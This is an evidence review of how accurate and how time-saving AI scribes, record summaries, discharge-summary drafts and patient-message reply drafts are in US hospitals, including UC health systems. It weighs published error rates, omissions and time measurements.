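Much of the difference comes from what researchers count as an error. Fox and colleagues gave the same AI model the same suspected errors with strict and then lenient instructions. It confirmed 9.3 percent of them under the strict instructions and 79.0 percent under the lenient ones. Depending on the standard, between 28 and 97 percent of the notes they sampled had an error.

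The strict standard probably misses real mistakes. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 suspected errors that the AI reviewers had rejected and judged all of them genuine, though Fox and colleagues acknowledge that clinicians may tend to agree with whatever someone flags for them. *Beyond human ears* describes a similar problem with fabrications, which some studies limit to factual inaccuracies while others include omissions.

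Error rates also depend on whether they are measured per sentence or per note. A widely cited evaluation, in which 50 doctors reviewed nearly 13,000 sentences, found fabrications in 1.47 percent of the sentences in notes, whereas UC Davis's 11.5 percent is a share of whole notes. If a note has 20 sentences and the errors are spread at random, the evaluation's rate means about a quarter of notes would contain a fabrication. Its omission rate, 3.45 percent, is a share of sentences in the transcript, so it isn't directly comparable with the fabrication rate. Fox and colleagues also point out that the research was affiliated with a vendor.

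Error rates also vary by product and type of visit. In the audit, the share of notes with an error ranged from 21 to 42 percent across the three products, though one received transcripts and the other two received audio. The share was 43 percent for British consultations with actors as patients, and 18 percent or less for scenarios the researchers wrote. So simulated visits don't always make scribes look worse, and it's hard to predict a UC clinic's error rate from either kind of simulation.

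Clinicians' own notes aren't a reliable standard for judging AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against the transcripts and found at least one significant discrepancy in each. One vendor's study found fabrications in 31 percent of its AI notes and 20 percent of physicians' notes for the same visits. A hospital deciding whether to use an AI scribe needs to know how its error rate compares with clinicians', but most error counts don't include that comparison.

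### Accents, interpreters and patients who speak little English

*Beyond Time Saved* reports that most evaluations of AI scribes have involved English-speaking patients in straightforward visits. This is a serious gap for UC because many Californians speak a language other than English with their doctors.

The Veterans Health Administration study included two cases with non-English accents, one with background noise and one with speech through a medical mask. The gap between AI and human notes was even wider in the noise and mask cases. With so few cases, the study can't isolate the effect of an accent. *Ambient scribe in general practice* found no differences by patients' age, background or education, but summaries were worse when patients switched languages during the consultation.

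*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026), which has UCLA coauthors, tested whether two AI scribes would repeat interpreters' mistakes in their notes. Medical students acted out five visits in Spanish and English, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. One scribe repeated 11 of the mistakes and the other repeated 12. They were most likely to repeat mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, with one scribe repeating 8 out of 10 and the other all 10.

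A doctor who spoke no Spanish would probably have written down the same mistakes, so the scribes may be no worse than such a doctor. One scribe recovered some of what the interpreter had left out, such as a child's wheezing. In another case, though, a patient said he didn't hear well, the interpreter left this out, and a scribe recorded "no other hearing problems".

The scribes repeated only two or three of the ten mistakes in interpreting the doctor's words, but a note that leaves out such a mistake can still mislead. In one visit the doctor said to take Tylenol every six hours, and the interpreter told the patient every four. Both notes recorded six, so anyone reading them later would wrongly assume that the patient had heard the same instruction. The researchers tested the scribes in August 2025 with a small set of scripted mistakes, so the percentages could be quite different in real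 clinics or with newer models.

### How carefully doctors edit

At UC Davis, the scribe's vendor measured how much physicians changed 960 of the drafts. The median change was 9 percent of the words, and individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 percent. Physicians left 14.9 percent of the drafts unedited.

The physicians who assessed drafts found nothing wrong with most of them, so the unedited notes aren't necessarily evidence of carelessness. Heavy editing doesn't show that a draft was inaccurate either. Ear, nose and throat specialists gave perfect scores to all 26 drafts they assessed, yet in the editing data, physicians in that specialty changed a median of 34 percent of the words. They may have been adding detail or rewriting the draft in their own style.

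Taylor suggests watching for changes in how many notes doctors edit heavily or not at all. A sudden rise in unedited notes could mean that the software has improved or that doctors have stopped reading closely, and someone would have to check the notes to find out which.

Patients and later doctors rely on the signed note. Anderson told Federal Practitioner that there was no current research on AI notes after clinicians had edited them. The published error rates therefore mostly describe drafts, and nobody knows how many of the mistakes reach the permanent record.

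### Discharge summaries

UCSF clinicians write nearly 59,000 discharge summaries a year, according to *GPT-4-DCS* (2025), a UCSF pilot proposal. On average, the physician writing the summary is the third to have looked after the patient, so they may have to reconstruct events they didn't see.

Andriole told the Regents that AI had improved the quality of UCLA Health's discharge summaries, the Daily Bruin reported. She said UCLA monitors them with a language model and focus groups of clinicians. UCLA doesn't appear to have published data showing that the summaries improved. UCLA Health's June article about its use of AI covers scribes and summaries of patients' charts but doesn't mention discharge summaries. It also isn't clear what Andriole meant by quality, since a summary can become easier to read while leaving out more.

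The strongest published UC evidence comes from UCSF. In *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025), 22 physicians reviewed discharge summary narratives for 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a physician or OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo had written them. They rated the two about equally, at 3.67 out of 5 for the AI and 3.77 for physicians, and had no clear preference. The AI narratives were more concise and coherent but less complete.

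The AI narratives also had more errors than the physicians' narratives, averaging 2.91 compared with 1.82. Most of the difference came from omissions, which were about twice as common in the AI narratives. Both the AI and the physicians produced fabrications, and the AI did so no more often.

The AI's errors were as harmful, on average, as the physicians'. Because the AI made more of them, its narratives scored 0.84 for overall potential harm on a scale from 0 to 7, compared with 0.36 for the physicians' narratives. Both scores are low. One AI narrative and no physician narratives had the potential to cause permanent harm, but one case is too few to estimate a rate.

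The hospital stays lasted only three to six days, and longer ones are probably harder to summarize. But GPT-4 Turbo is several generations old, and a current model may well leave out less.

*Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries* found a similar pattern in 292 pairs of summaries at a Dutch hospital. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' and more concise, but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3 percent of the AI summaries and 95.5 percent of the physicians'.

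Stanford let physicians use AI-drafted summaries for real patients. Stanford Report (2026) describes the results as safe. Physicians rated 88 of the 100 summaries with detailed feedback as posing no potential for harm, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. The most common problem was missing information (25 percent), followed by factual mistakes (20 percent) and made-up content (2 percent). Physicians rated one summary as likely to cause moderate harm, but independent reviewers later decided that it posed no risk, according to Digital Watch's *Stanford Medicine pilot finds safe use of AI in clinical summaries*. Physicians thought they were saving more than 10 minutes per summary, but they appeared to save three at most, based on the logs.

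In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization* (2025), ten resident physicians edited AI-written and human-written summaries of hospital stays. They had ten minutes to review each patient's record and three to edit the text, according to Subramanian and Rosner's *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries* (2025). The AI drafts needed less editing than the human ones and, unlike those at UCSF, were more complete. But they also contained more fabrications, some of which remained after editing.

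The residents didn't know the patients, so a doctor who had treated them might have caught more errors. Subramanian and Rosner, who worked on the UCSF study, worry that AI drafts could lead doctors to sign off on errors they wouldn't have made themselves. The experiment's drafting tool linked its statements to the notes they came from. These links should make false statements quicker to check, but they can't show what the draft left out.

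### What a second language model can catch

UCLA's use of a language model to review summaries is sensible because clinicians can't recheck every document. The review protects against some kinds of error better than others.

Language models are fairly good at checking the statements in a text. Fox and colleagues cite a test in which an AI checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2 percent of the statements in hospital summaries. When a statement is false, the model has a specific sentence to compare with the record.

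Language models are much worse at noticing omissions from a note than added or altered statements. In their second paper, Fox and colleagues made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and asked language models to score them. Across eight reviewer setups, the models gave the flawed note the lower score 79 to 94 percent of the time when the error was an added or altered statement, but only 50 to 63 percent of the time when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50 percent. Rewording the instructions or having the models vote didn't fix the problem.

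Omissions are probably hard to detect because they leave no sentence to check. A good note also leaves out much of the conversation, so the reviewer has to decide which omissions matter. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version caught 36.9 percent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 percent of the complete ones.

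A reviewing model can also miss errors when the text it checks against is wrong or incomplete. If the software mishears "hydralazine" and writes "hydroxyzine" in the transcript, a model that compares the note with the transcript will approve the mistake. Some of the items missing from Stanford's summaries were lab and pathology results stored outside the clinical notes, and a second model with only those notes wouldn't find them either.

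*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of the research, suggests using language models to flag problems for clinicians and retesting the models periodically, because a model that works well in one hospital may not work as well in another.

UCLA's system could be better than the ones in these studies, but the Daily Bruin doesn't report what the reviewing model checks or how often it is right. In the UCSF study, the AI's most common errors were omissions, the kind of error a reviewing model is most likely to miss. Focus groups can tell UCLA which problems clinicians have noticed, but to find the rest, clinicians would need to compare a random sample of signed summaries with the full hospital records.

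## Can ChatGPT summarize a patient's record?

ChatGPT can summarize a patient's record, and most doctors who have tried similar tools found them useful. But neither UCSF nor OpenAI appears to have published a figure for how often its summaries leave out something important. When doctors at UC San Diego and at NYU Langone in New York tested a summary tool made by Epic, they complained about missing information far more often than about false statements.

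### Too much to read

Outpatient clinicians spend close to 80 minutes a day reading patients' files before appointments, according to an estimate cited in *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* (Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues, 2025). That works out to a few minutes per patient. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that notes grew 60 percent longer over a decade.

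Patients who transfer to Stanford Hospital for advanced care sometimes arrive with hundreds of pages of history, according to Stanford's *AI lets clinicians ‘chat’ with medical records*. A doctor with five minutes can read the latest notes and search for a few words, but will miss things. It is therefore fairer to compare an AI summary with what a hurried doctor would find than with a full reading of the file.

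A summary can also turn up something nobody was looking for. Stanford built a tool, ChatEHR, that lets clinicians ask questions about a patient's record. *Adoption and Use of LLMs at an Academic Medical Center* (Shah, Ambers and colleagues, 2026) includes one user's account of a lymph node biopsy that almost 70 laboratory stains had failed to explain. ChatEHR turned up another hospital's earlier diagnosis of a rare form of squamous cell carcinoma, which specialists then confirmed. This is a single anecdote from a satisfied user, but measuring only the minutes saved would miss this kind of benefit.

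### How ChatGPT connects to Epic

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that hospitals could connect their Epic records to ChatGPT for Healthcare, a version of ChatGPT for medical organizations that it introduced in January. UCSF is a pilot partner. OpenAI's *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026) says clinicians can either work in ChatGPT and bring in information from the patient's record, or open ChatGPT inside Epic without leaving the patient's file. Ganeshan's plan to add ChatGPT to the medical records software, which administrators still have to approve, sounds like the second option.

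In both cases, the clinician can ask what has changed since the patient's last visit, or which recent lab results to look at before today's appointment. They don't have to copy text from the record into a chat window, a step that discouraged Stanford's clinicians from using an earlier tool.

OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* explains how ChatGPT gets patient data from Epic. The hospital's Epic team first enables OpenAI's app and confirms which kinds of data it may read. An administrator then chooses which staff can use the connection, and each person signs in with their own Epic account. When a clinician asks about a patient, ChatGPT can retrieve only information the clinician already has permission to see. OpenAI tells hospitals to test the connection on invented patients first, and hospitals also need a privacy contract that covers their use of patient data.

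This arrangement protects privacy but limits what the summary can include. ChatGPT can't summarize types of data that the hospital hasn't approved or the connection doesn't supply, but the summary could still read like a complete history.

The connection is also read-only for now, so ChatGPT can't use it to change the record, place an order or message a patient. A mistaken summary has no effect until a person acts on it, but a mistake could still enter the record if a doctor copied it into a note. In a survey of the 22 clinicians who tried Epic's tool at NYU Langone, 18 percent said they had put text from the summaries in their notes.

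ChatGPT's answers link to the parts of the record that support them. A doctor who reads that a patient stopped taking a drug in March can look up the source instead of searching the whole file. But as with AI-drafted discharge summaries, the links don't help a doctor find what the summary leaves out.

UCSF also describes ChartGPT, a tool it developed with OpenAI to search and summarize records inside its Epic system. This may be the tool Ganeshan's team tested, or an earlier version of it, but UCSF's description doesn't make this clear.

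### UCSF's test with 100 clinicians

In Ganeshan's test with 100 clinicians, AI saved physicians time in 80 percent of the trials, the Daily Bruin reported. This is encouraging because, if the researchers timed each clinician with and without the tool on similar records, a tool that had no effect on speed would seem faster only about half the time.

But the newspaper doesn't report how the team measured time. Clinicians may simply have said whether they thought the tool was quicker, and doctors at UCSF and Stanford have misjudged how much time other AI tools saved them.

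The number of minutes saved or lost is missing too. Suppose ChatGPT saved one minute on each of eight records but added five minutes on each of two others, perhaps because the doctor had to track down a confusing statement. It would have saved time in 80 percent of trials but wasted two minutes overall.

It also isn't clear what the team compared ChatGPT with. In April, UCSF introduced a summary tool made by Epic for outpatient visits, according to UCSF's *Ambulatory APeX Updates* (2026). Beating an unaided search through the file would justify having a summary tool, but ChatGPT would need to do better than Epic's tool to be worth adding.

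The most serious gap in the reported result is accuracy. A test that measures only speed can favor a worse summary, because a summary that omits half of the patient's problems is quicker to read than one that includes them all. OpenAI also advises clinicians to review the source record before relying on an answer, which takes time. The reported result doesn't show whether the clinicians did this or whether the 80 percent figure accounts for the time spent reviewing.

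UCSF may well have answers to all of this. In OpenAI's September announcement, Gunasekaran said cautiously that the technology "has the potential" to reduce the time clinicians spend on records and that UCSF was working with frontline teams to validate it. The figure Ganeshan gave in November is a reasonable basis for a larger test, but it provides little evidence about whether the summaries are good enough to rely on.

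### What OpenAI's safety ratings measure

OpenAI had physicians evaluate ChatGPT's answers in 27 clinical uses of connected records, including pre-visit reviews and medication summaries. They judged the responses safe in 99.1 percent of 4,363 ratings, or all but about 39.

Those 39 ratings may cover fewer than 39 answers, since several physicians could have rated the same one. OpenAI doesn't describe these ratings or report how they were spread across the 27 uses. Each use had about 160 ratings on average, so in the extreme case that all 39 fell within one use of that size, about a quarter of its ratings would be "unsafe". A hospital deciding which uses to allow would want the breakdown.

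OpenAI also doesn't define "safe" in the announcement. It probably means that the physician saw nothing likely to harm the patient, but an answer can meet that standard and still be incomplete. One of the summaries in UC San Diego's test failed to mention that doctors were evaluating the patient for a kidney transplant. Someone who read only the summary would have found nothing alarming and couldn't have noticed the omission without reading the notes. OpenAI doesn't report whether its physicians compared each answer with the full record.

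Of the 22 clinicians at NYU Langone who used Epic's tool, 21 (95.5 percent) rated its safety as good or better, but only 13 did so for its completeness. The safety rating alone would give too favorable a picture of the tool.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), a UCSF study of GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, found a similar split across 100 emergency visits. The summaries omitted relevant information in 47 percent of cases and contained fabrications in 42 percent, but the errors averaged only 0.57 out of 7 for potential harm. Most omissions probably don't hurt anyone, because the doctor learns the missing fact some other way or doesn't need it that day. Still, low average harm doesn't make a summary a reliable account of the record.

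OpenAI also reports that physicians rated the accuracy of more than 93 percent of answers as "good" or better. The questions were about public healthcare data, so this figure doesn't measure how well ChatGPT summarizes a patient's record.

### Tests of similar tools

Researchers have published more detail about other tools that summarize records. At UC San Diego, Kahl and colleagues had ten physicians try Epic's tool on recent records before the hospital introduced it. Silberlust and colleagues gave the tool to 22 volunteers at NYU Langone and compared the time they spent reading records before and after they received it. Shah and colleagues used an AI model to look for errors in summaries that Stanford clinicians had requested from ChatEHR. Duke University's hospital system tested its own tool, Scout, in a randomized trial, which Gao, Balu and colleagues describe in *A Randomized Controlled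 Trial and Pilot of Scout*.

| Study | What it tested | Missing information | False statements | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kahl and colleagues | Epic's tool, 147 summaries with written comments | 46 comments | 5 comments | Not measured |
| Silberlust and colleagues | Epic's tool, 444 summaries with feedback | 19.3% of summaries too short or missing something important | 2.9% of summaries | 18 seconds less per visit, possibly chance |
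| Shah and colleagues | ChatEHR, 719 summaries | Not counted | 2.33 per summary, as judged by AI | Assumed, not measured |
| Gao and colleagues | Scout, 200 tasks by 20 staff | More complete than work done without it | About as accurate as work done without it | 3.6 minutes less per task |

The two tests of Epic's tool probably understate what today's technology can do. UC San Diego's version ran on the original GPT-4 from March 2023. It could handle only 8,192 tokens, or roughly 6,000 words, for the notes and the summary combined, and one physician complained that it had summarized just two notes. Newer models can take in far more text.

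A larger limit won't fix every omission, though. The researchers counted 27 complaints about the limit separately from the 46 comments about missing information. In many of those 46, the tool had read the note containing the fact but left the fact out.

Kahl and colleagues think some of these omissions came from giving every doctor the same kind of summary. An emergency physician and a primary care doctor look for different things in a record. ChatGPT may have an advantage because a doctor can ask it for what they need, such as changes in a patient's heart medications. But a doctor won't ask about a problem they don't know the patient has, so the general summary still has to be good.

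False statements were rarer, but some could have been dangerous. One summary at UC San Diego described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when the note said severe. One at NYU Langone wrongly stated that a patient wasn't taking a blood thinner. Both statements sound ordinary, so a doctor in a hurry would have little reason to question them. NYU's reviewers also found that some summaries clinicians had reported as wrong were right, and the clinicians had overlooked the information in the record.

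Stanford measured ChatEHR's errors differently, and its figure looks much worse, at more than two false statements per summary. An AI model split each summary into claims and checked them against the record. It found an average of 0.73 claims per summary with no support and 1.60 that contradicted the record. Common mistakes in an earlier sample included putting events in the wrong order, confusing lab values and misstating who had done something. Half of the summaries had no more than one unsupported claim.

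The AI reviewer probably overcounted unsupported claims. When Duke used a version of the same method on Scout, people checked the results for five patients and found that the record supported 11 of the 17 claims the AI had flagged as unsupported. If the same proportion of Stanford's flagged claims were false alarms, the true figure would be about 0.8 unsupported claims per summary. This estimate is very rough because five patients is a tiny sample and the hospitals' tools differ. The method also can't count omissions.

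### How much time they save

At NYU Langone, the average time clinicians spent reading a record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds. That difference would add up to six minutes a day for a doctor with 20 patients. Of the 17 clinicians with complete data, 11 became faster and six became slower. NYU could truthfully have said that the tool saved time for 65 percent of them, even though the overall change wasn't statistically significant.

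The six clinicians who had been spending the longest on records saved 49 seconds per visit, while the other eleven saved one second. Summaries may help most where records are complicated, which would benefit UC. But the study had no comparison group, so some of the time savings might have happened without the summaries.

Stanford's financial estimate for ChatEHR is much more optimistic. Shah and colleagues assume each question saves 10 minutes of searching. If 100 people each ask three questions a day, that saves 50 hours a day, worth about $2.2 million a year. The researchers acknowledge that the 10 minutes is an assumption, but it is three times as long as NYU's clinicians spent on the whole record. It could be realistic for Stanford's heaviest users, radiologists and infectious disease specialists, who may have to search through years of notes, but it can't apply to a typical clinic visit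 at NYU.

Scout has the best evidence of saving time. Duke's researchers asked 20 doctors, nurses and other staff to complete structured tasks, such as gathering the facts a panel of cancer specialists would need. Each participant did five cases with Scout and five without it, in random order. The typical time fell from 9.67 minutes to 6.03, including time spent typing requests and waiting for answers. The researchers told participants to verify their work when they used Scout, so the saving doesn't come just from skipping checks.

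Senior physicians then scored the finished work without knowing which tool had produced it. Work done with Scout scored 0.84 points higher for completeness on a 0-to-10 scale, and about the same for accuracy. So clinicians who search a record by hand also leave things out, and a good tool whose output they check can reduce omissions.

This is probably the strongest published argument for UC's plan, but it has limits. The team that built Scout also ran the trial, and the physicians who scored the work had chosen the cases. Filling in a form about an unfamiliar patient also takes more care than glancing at a summary outside the exam room. Participants felt slightly less sure how well they had done when they used Scout, which the researchers think is partly because participants had found less of the information themselves.

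A trial at UCLA should give a better idea of what happens in ordinary clinics. *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a plan to randomly assign 284 outpatient clinicians to use Epic's summary tool or work as usual for 90 days, before UCLA introduces the tool more widely. The main outcome is how demanding the clinicians find their work, and the researchers will also examine time logs and patients' ratings of their care. The listed outcomes don't include the summaries' accuracy, and the trial doesn't test ChatGPT.

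### Would a doctor notice what is missing?

*CARE* (2026) tested how well clinicians find omissions in summaries when they have the original text. Three clinicians reviewed summaries of visits and hospital stays, and without help they found about half of the true omissions. When software highlighted sentences that the summary might have left out, the share that either they or the software identified rose to 79 percent. The software raised many false alarms, and the three clinicians coauthored the study, so these numbers are very preliminary. The clinicians also knew they were looking for omissions, so a doctor preparing for a busy clinic would probably find fewer.

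Five of the 22 NYU clinicians (23 percent) said they sometimes skipped the full notes because they had the summary. A summary saves little time if the doctor reads everything anyway. Kahl and colleagues recommend treating a summary as a starting point when time is short, not as a replacement for reading the record, but a doctor short of time may read only the summary.

### 100,000 views a week

UC San Diego's clinicians already open AI summaries more than 100,000 times a week, according to Singh's August presentation. He didn't name the product. It may be Epic's tool, which the hospital tested in 2024, and nothing in the presentation suggests it is ChatGPT.

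Even so, the number gives an idea of how often clinicians at one UC health system would open a flawed summary, even if the error rate were small. If 0.9 percent of the summaries were unsafe, as OpenAI's ratings imply, clinicians would open an unsafe one about 900 times a week. At NYU's rates, they would open a summary with a false statement about 2,900 times a week, and one that was too short or missing something important about 19,300 times a week.

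These are illustrations, not estimates of harm. Several people may open the same summary, and NYU's clinicians chose which summaries to comment on. Doctors would also catch some of the errors, and many of the rest wouldn't affect a patient's care.

An individual doctor would struggle to notice a problem this size. At OpenAI's rate, a doctor who read 20 summaries a day would get an unsafe one about once a week, and might not recognize it. After a few months of apparently good summaries, the doctor could reasonably conclude that the tool was reliable, while the hospital was still getting hundreds of unsafe summaries a week.

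## Does AI help answer patients' written questions?

AI that drafts replies to patients' messages saves clinicians little or no time in most hospitals that have measured it, and clinicians often use only about one draft in five. Many still find answering messages less tiring with the drafts, and patients tend to like the AI's wording. The main danger is that a busy doctor will send a draft without noticing a serious mistake in it.

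### More messages, but no fewer visits

A patient portal, such as Epic's MyChart, is a secure website or app where patients read test results and write to their clinic. Jane Long of New York University and her colleagues studied 140 million Epic records and published the results in JAMA in June 2026. Between 2020 and 2025, the number of portal messages the average patient wrote each year rose 153 percent, from 0.99 to 2.50, according to HealthDay's *Patient portals now routine part of health care* (2026).

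The messages mostly added to other kinds of contact. Phone calls fell by only 6 percent, and after the pandemic office visits returned to between two and three per patient per year, according to NYU Langone Health's *Digital health tools are reshaping healthcare*. NYU Langone also gives higher figures for messages, rising from 2.2 to 5.4 a year, and doesn't explain the difference, but the number more than doubled in both sets of figures.

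A clinic that receives all the messages from 10,000 patients would have received 9,900 a year at the 2020 rate and 25,000 at the 2025 rate. *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, by Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues, cites research in which each message added more than two minutes of work in the medical record. The 15,100 extra messages would therefore add more than 500 hours of work a year.

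According to AJMC (2026), Long and her colleagues want hospitals to hire staff and set aside time to answer patients' messages, and they want insurers to pay for that work. Otherwise, clinicians will keep answering messages unpaid in the evening, or some patients will get no answer. Software that wrote good replies would probably cost much less than extra staff, which explains why hospitals were quick to try it.

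AI would help some patients more than others. Healthcare Dive reports that women, people aged 40 to 64 and people in better-off neighborhoods send the most messages, so quicker replies would do little for patients who seldom use the portal.

### How the software drafts a reply

Small and colleagues explain that Epic's software first uses a language model to sort a patient's message into one of four categories: test results, refills, paperwork or general medical advice. The category determines the prompt, or instructions, for the model that drafts the reply, and which parts of the patient's record are included. If a patient writes that she is running out of blood pressure tablets, the software treats this as a refill request and adds her current medication list. For a question about a blood test, it would add recent results.

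The model then writes a draft reply. On one day in January 2024, this took an average of 55 seconds, according to *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024). The doctor sees the draft with the patient's message and can click "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". If no draft arrives within four minutes, the doctor sees the message without one. Nothing goes to the patient until the doctor sends it.

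Because the model receives only part of the record, it can write a reasonable-sounding reply that the patient's own doctor wouldn't give. Tai-Seale and colleagues give the example of a patient with elbow pain. The tool wrote that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary, although it wasn't supposed to give clinical advice. The doctor kept the draft's friendly opening sentence and replaced the rest, explaining that an X-ray was unlikely to show much unless the patient had injured the elbow, and that an examination should come first.

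In another example, a pharmacy had only one dose of a patient's medicine in stock. The AI draft offered to prescribe that dose and recommended an appointment to discuss the change. As in the previous example, the doctor had to add medical judgment to the AI's pleasantries, keeping the good wishes for the patient's trip to Thailand but asking whether the dose was too high.

### Flagging urgent messages at UCLA

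UCLA has also built an AI tool that picks out urgent messages from patients so that a nurse can respond sooner. The tool doesn't answer the messages itself. Albert Duntugan, UCLA Health's chief data officer, told Thomas in 2024 that about a dozen nurses normally look through the messages for urgent ones. For example, a patient might write that it feels as if an elephant is standing on his chest, without realizing that he may be having a heart attack.

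*Utilizing artificial intelligence for clinical decision support* (Shah, Pang and colleagues, 2023) describes how UCLA developed the model using 15,537 messages, including 1,383 that counted as high-risk on a checklist for sorting patients' phone calls. The model gives each new message a risk score, and messages that score above 0.5 go to the top of the queue.

In a test on more than 15,000 messages, the model found 75 percent of the high-risk ones. Of the messages it flagged, 52 percent were high-risk. It left 99 percent of the ordinary messages unflagged. These figures imply that about 1.4 percent of the messages in the test were high-risk. In 10,000 such messages, the model would flag about 105 of the 140 high-risk ones, along with about 100 ordinary ones, and miss the other 35.

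The researchers also report 99 percent accuracy, but because so few messages are urgent, a tool that never flagged any would be almost as accurate.

A false alarm does little harm, since a nurse reads an ordinary message earlier than necessary. An urgent message that the tool misses waits about as long as it would have without the tool, unless staff begin to assume that unflagged messages are safe to leave. When the researchers described the tool, UCLA was still working out whether it sped up replies. A similar tool at Kaiser Permanente in Southern California sped up responses by nearly 17 hours, according to TechTarget's *NLP patient portal add-on helps docs read messages faster*. Sorting messages may well be a safer use of AI than drafting replies, because patients never receive anything the AI wrote.

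### From Reddit to MyChart

UC San Diego's work on draft replies began with a comparison of ChatGPT and doctors. In 2023, John Ayers and his colleagues took 195 questions that doctors had answered on AskDocs, a Reddit forum for medical questions where moderators check the credentials of people who answer as professionals. The researchers had ChatGPT answer the same questions, and three licensed health professionals compared each pair of answers without knowing which one ChatGPT had written.

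Evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answers to doctors' answers 79 percent of the time, according to the Qualcomm Institute's *Study finds ChatGPT outperforms physicians in providing high-quality, empathetic advice*. They rated 78.5 percent of ChatGPT's answers good or very good, compared with 22.1 percent of the doctors'. They found 45.1 percent of ChatGPT's answers empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the doctors'. Mike Hogarth, one of the researchers, said hospitals should introduce such tools as part of a randomized trial to see how they affect doctors and patients.

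Christopher Longhurst, another of the researchers, was UC San Diego Health's chief medical officer. He told Becker's Hospital Review (*Why UC San Diego Health is piloting Epic, Microsoft's AI integration*) that he had shared the results with a leader at Epic and that the hospital system then joined a pilot. Stanford and UW Health in Wisconsin were the other early participants. Epic announced UC San Diego's involvement in April 2023, and two months later a small group of its doctors could use GPT-4 to draft MyChart replies, according to UC San Diego Today's *Introducing Dr. Chatbot*. Longhurst thought doctors could be as empathetic as a chatbot but didn't always have the time.

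Tai-Seale and colleagues studied how the drafts affected doctors' time. They randomly assigned 52 primary care doctors who had volunteered, 25 to get the drafts immediately and 27 to get them three weeks later. They compared both groups with 70 doctors in the same departments who didn't take part. The researchers examined 10,679 replies, using the medical record's log of when a doctor selected a message, began a reply and sent it.

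With the drafts, doctors spent 21.8 percent longer reading before they began a reply (confidence interval 5.2 to 41.0 percent), and their replies were 17.9 percent longer (10.1 to 26.2 percent). The time they spent replying fell by 5.9 percent, but the confidence interval ran from a 16.6 percent fall to a 6.2 percent rise, so reply time may not have changed.

The differences were a few seconds per message. For the doctors who got the drafts first, the extra time reading roughly canceled out the time saved writing. Their median reading time rose from 26 to 31 seconds, and their median time spent replying was 70 seconds before the pilot and 65 seconds in its second three weeks.

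The study followed doctors for at most six weeks after they got the drafts, so they may have become quicker later. It was also designed to detect a 20 percent time saving and could have missed a smaller one. But a hospital hoping to ease doctors' message load would have wanted to save them more than a few seconds.

### Why better answers didn't save time

The two UC San Diego studies can both be right because they measured different things. Ayers and his colleagues compared finished answers, and nobody had to check ChatGPT's before a patient relied on it. Tai-Seale and colleagues timed doctors who had to read the patient's message, check the draft and correct any mistakes. A thorough, sympathetic answer may please the patient, but it also gives the doctor more to check.

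There also wasn't much time to save, because the typical doctor in the pilot spent little more than a minute on each reply before having AI drafts. And some requests require a medical decision as well as a reply. When a patient asks for a refill, for example, someone still has to decide whether the patient should be taking the drug.

The questions were different too. People who post on Reddit have to give strangers the background, while a patient writing to her own doctor may just ask whether her results are okay. When Small and colleagues prepared messages for outside doctors to judge, they excluded 53 of the first 112 because no one could properly assess the reply without other information, such as lab values or medication names.

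Much of ChatGPT's advantage on Reddit disappeared when AI answered real patients. Small and colleagues had 16 primary care doctors rate replies to NYU patients without knowing whether GPT-4 or the clinic's staff had written them. The doctors rated the information about equally, at 3.53 out of 5 for the AI and 3.41 for the staff. They scored the AI higher for communication, but were only slightly more likely to prefer starting from its draft over a blank page, at 69 percent of the time compared with 65 percent for the staff's replies.

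The doctors rating the replies also disagreed with each other, and their opinions on whether the same reply was usable were almost unrelated. This may help explain why it is so hard to write drafts that a whole clinic wants, since a draft that suits one doctor can seem wordy, cold or irrelevant to another.

### How often clinicians use the drafts

By May 2025, hundreds of other institutions had adopted the tool that UC San Diego helped pilot, according to *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* (2025). But *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a UC Irvine review of 23 studies, found that clinicians' use rates for AI drafts ranged from 12 to about 36 percent in live pilots. In one pilot, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing.

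Two other sources give more recent results. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* covers messages from the ten months ending in August 2024. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes the first test of this kind in a hospital where English isn't the working language.

| Source | Setting | How often clinicians started with the draft | Time |
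|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Stanford, 9,621 drafts | 20% | No change in reading or writing |
| NYU Tandon | NYU Langone, over 55,000 messages | 19.4% | 331 seconds per reply with a draft, 355 from scratch |
| *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* | Non-English hospital | 58% | Quicker writing when the draft was suitable, slower reading, about the same overall |

NYU's 24-second difference is the most encouraging time result in the table, but it applies only when a clinician uses the draft. For every 100 drafts, clinicians used about 19 and saved a little under eight minutes. Spending six seconds looking at each of the other 81 would use up all of that time. Clinicians may also have used the drafts for easier messages, which they would have answered faster anyway. The NYU researchers suggest drafting replies only to messages where a draft is likely to help, which seems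 sensible given these numbers.

The 58 percent in the non-English hospital shows that low use isn't inevitable. Even there, though, clinicians saved no time overall.

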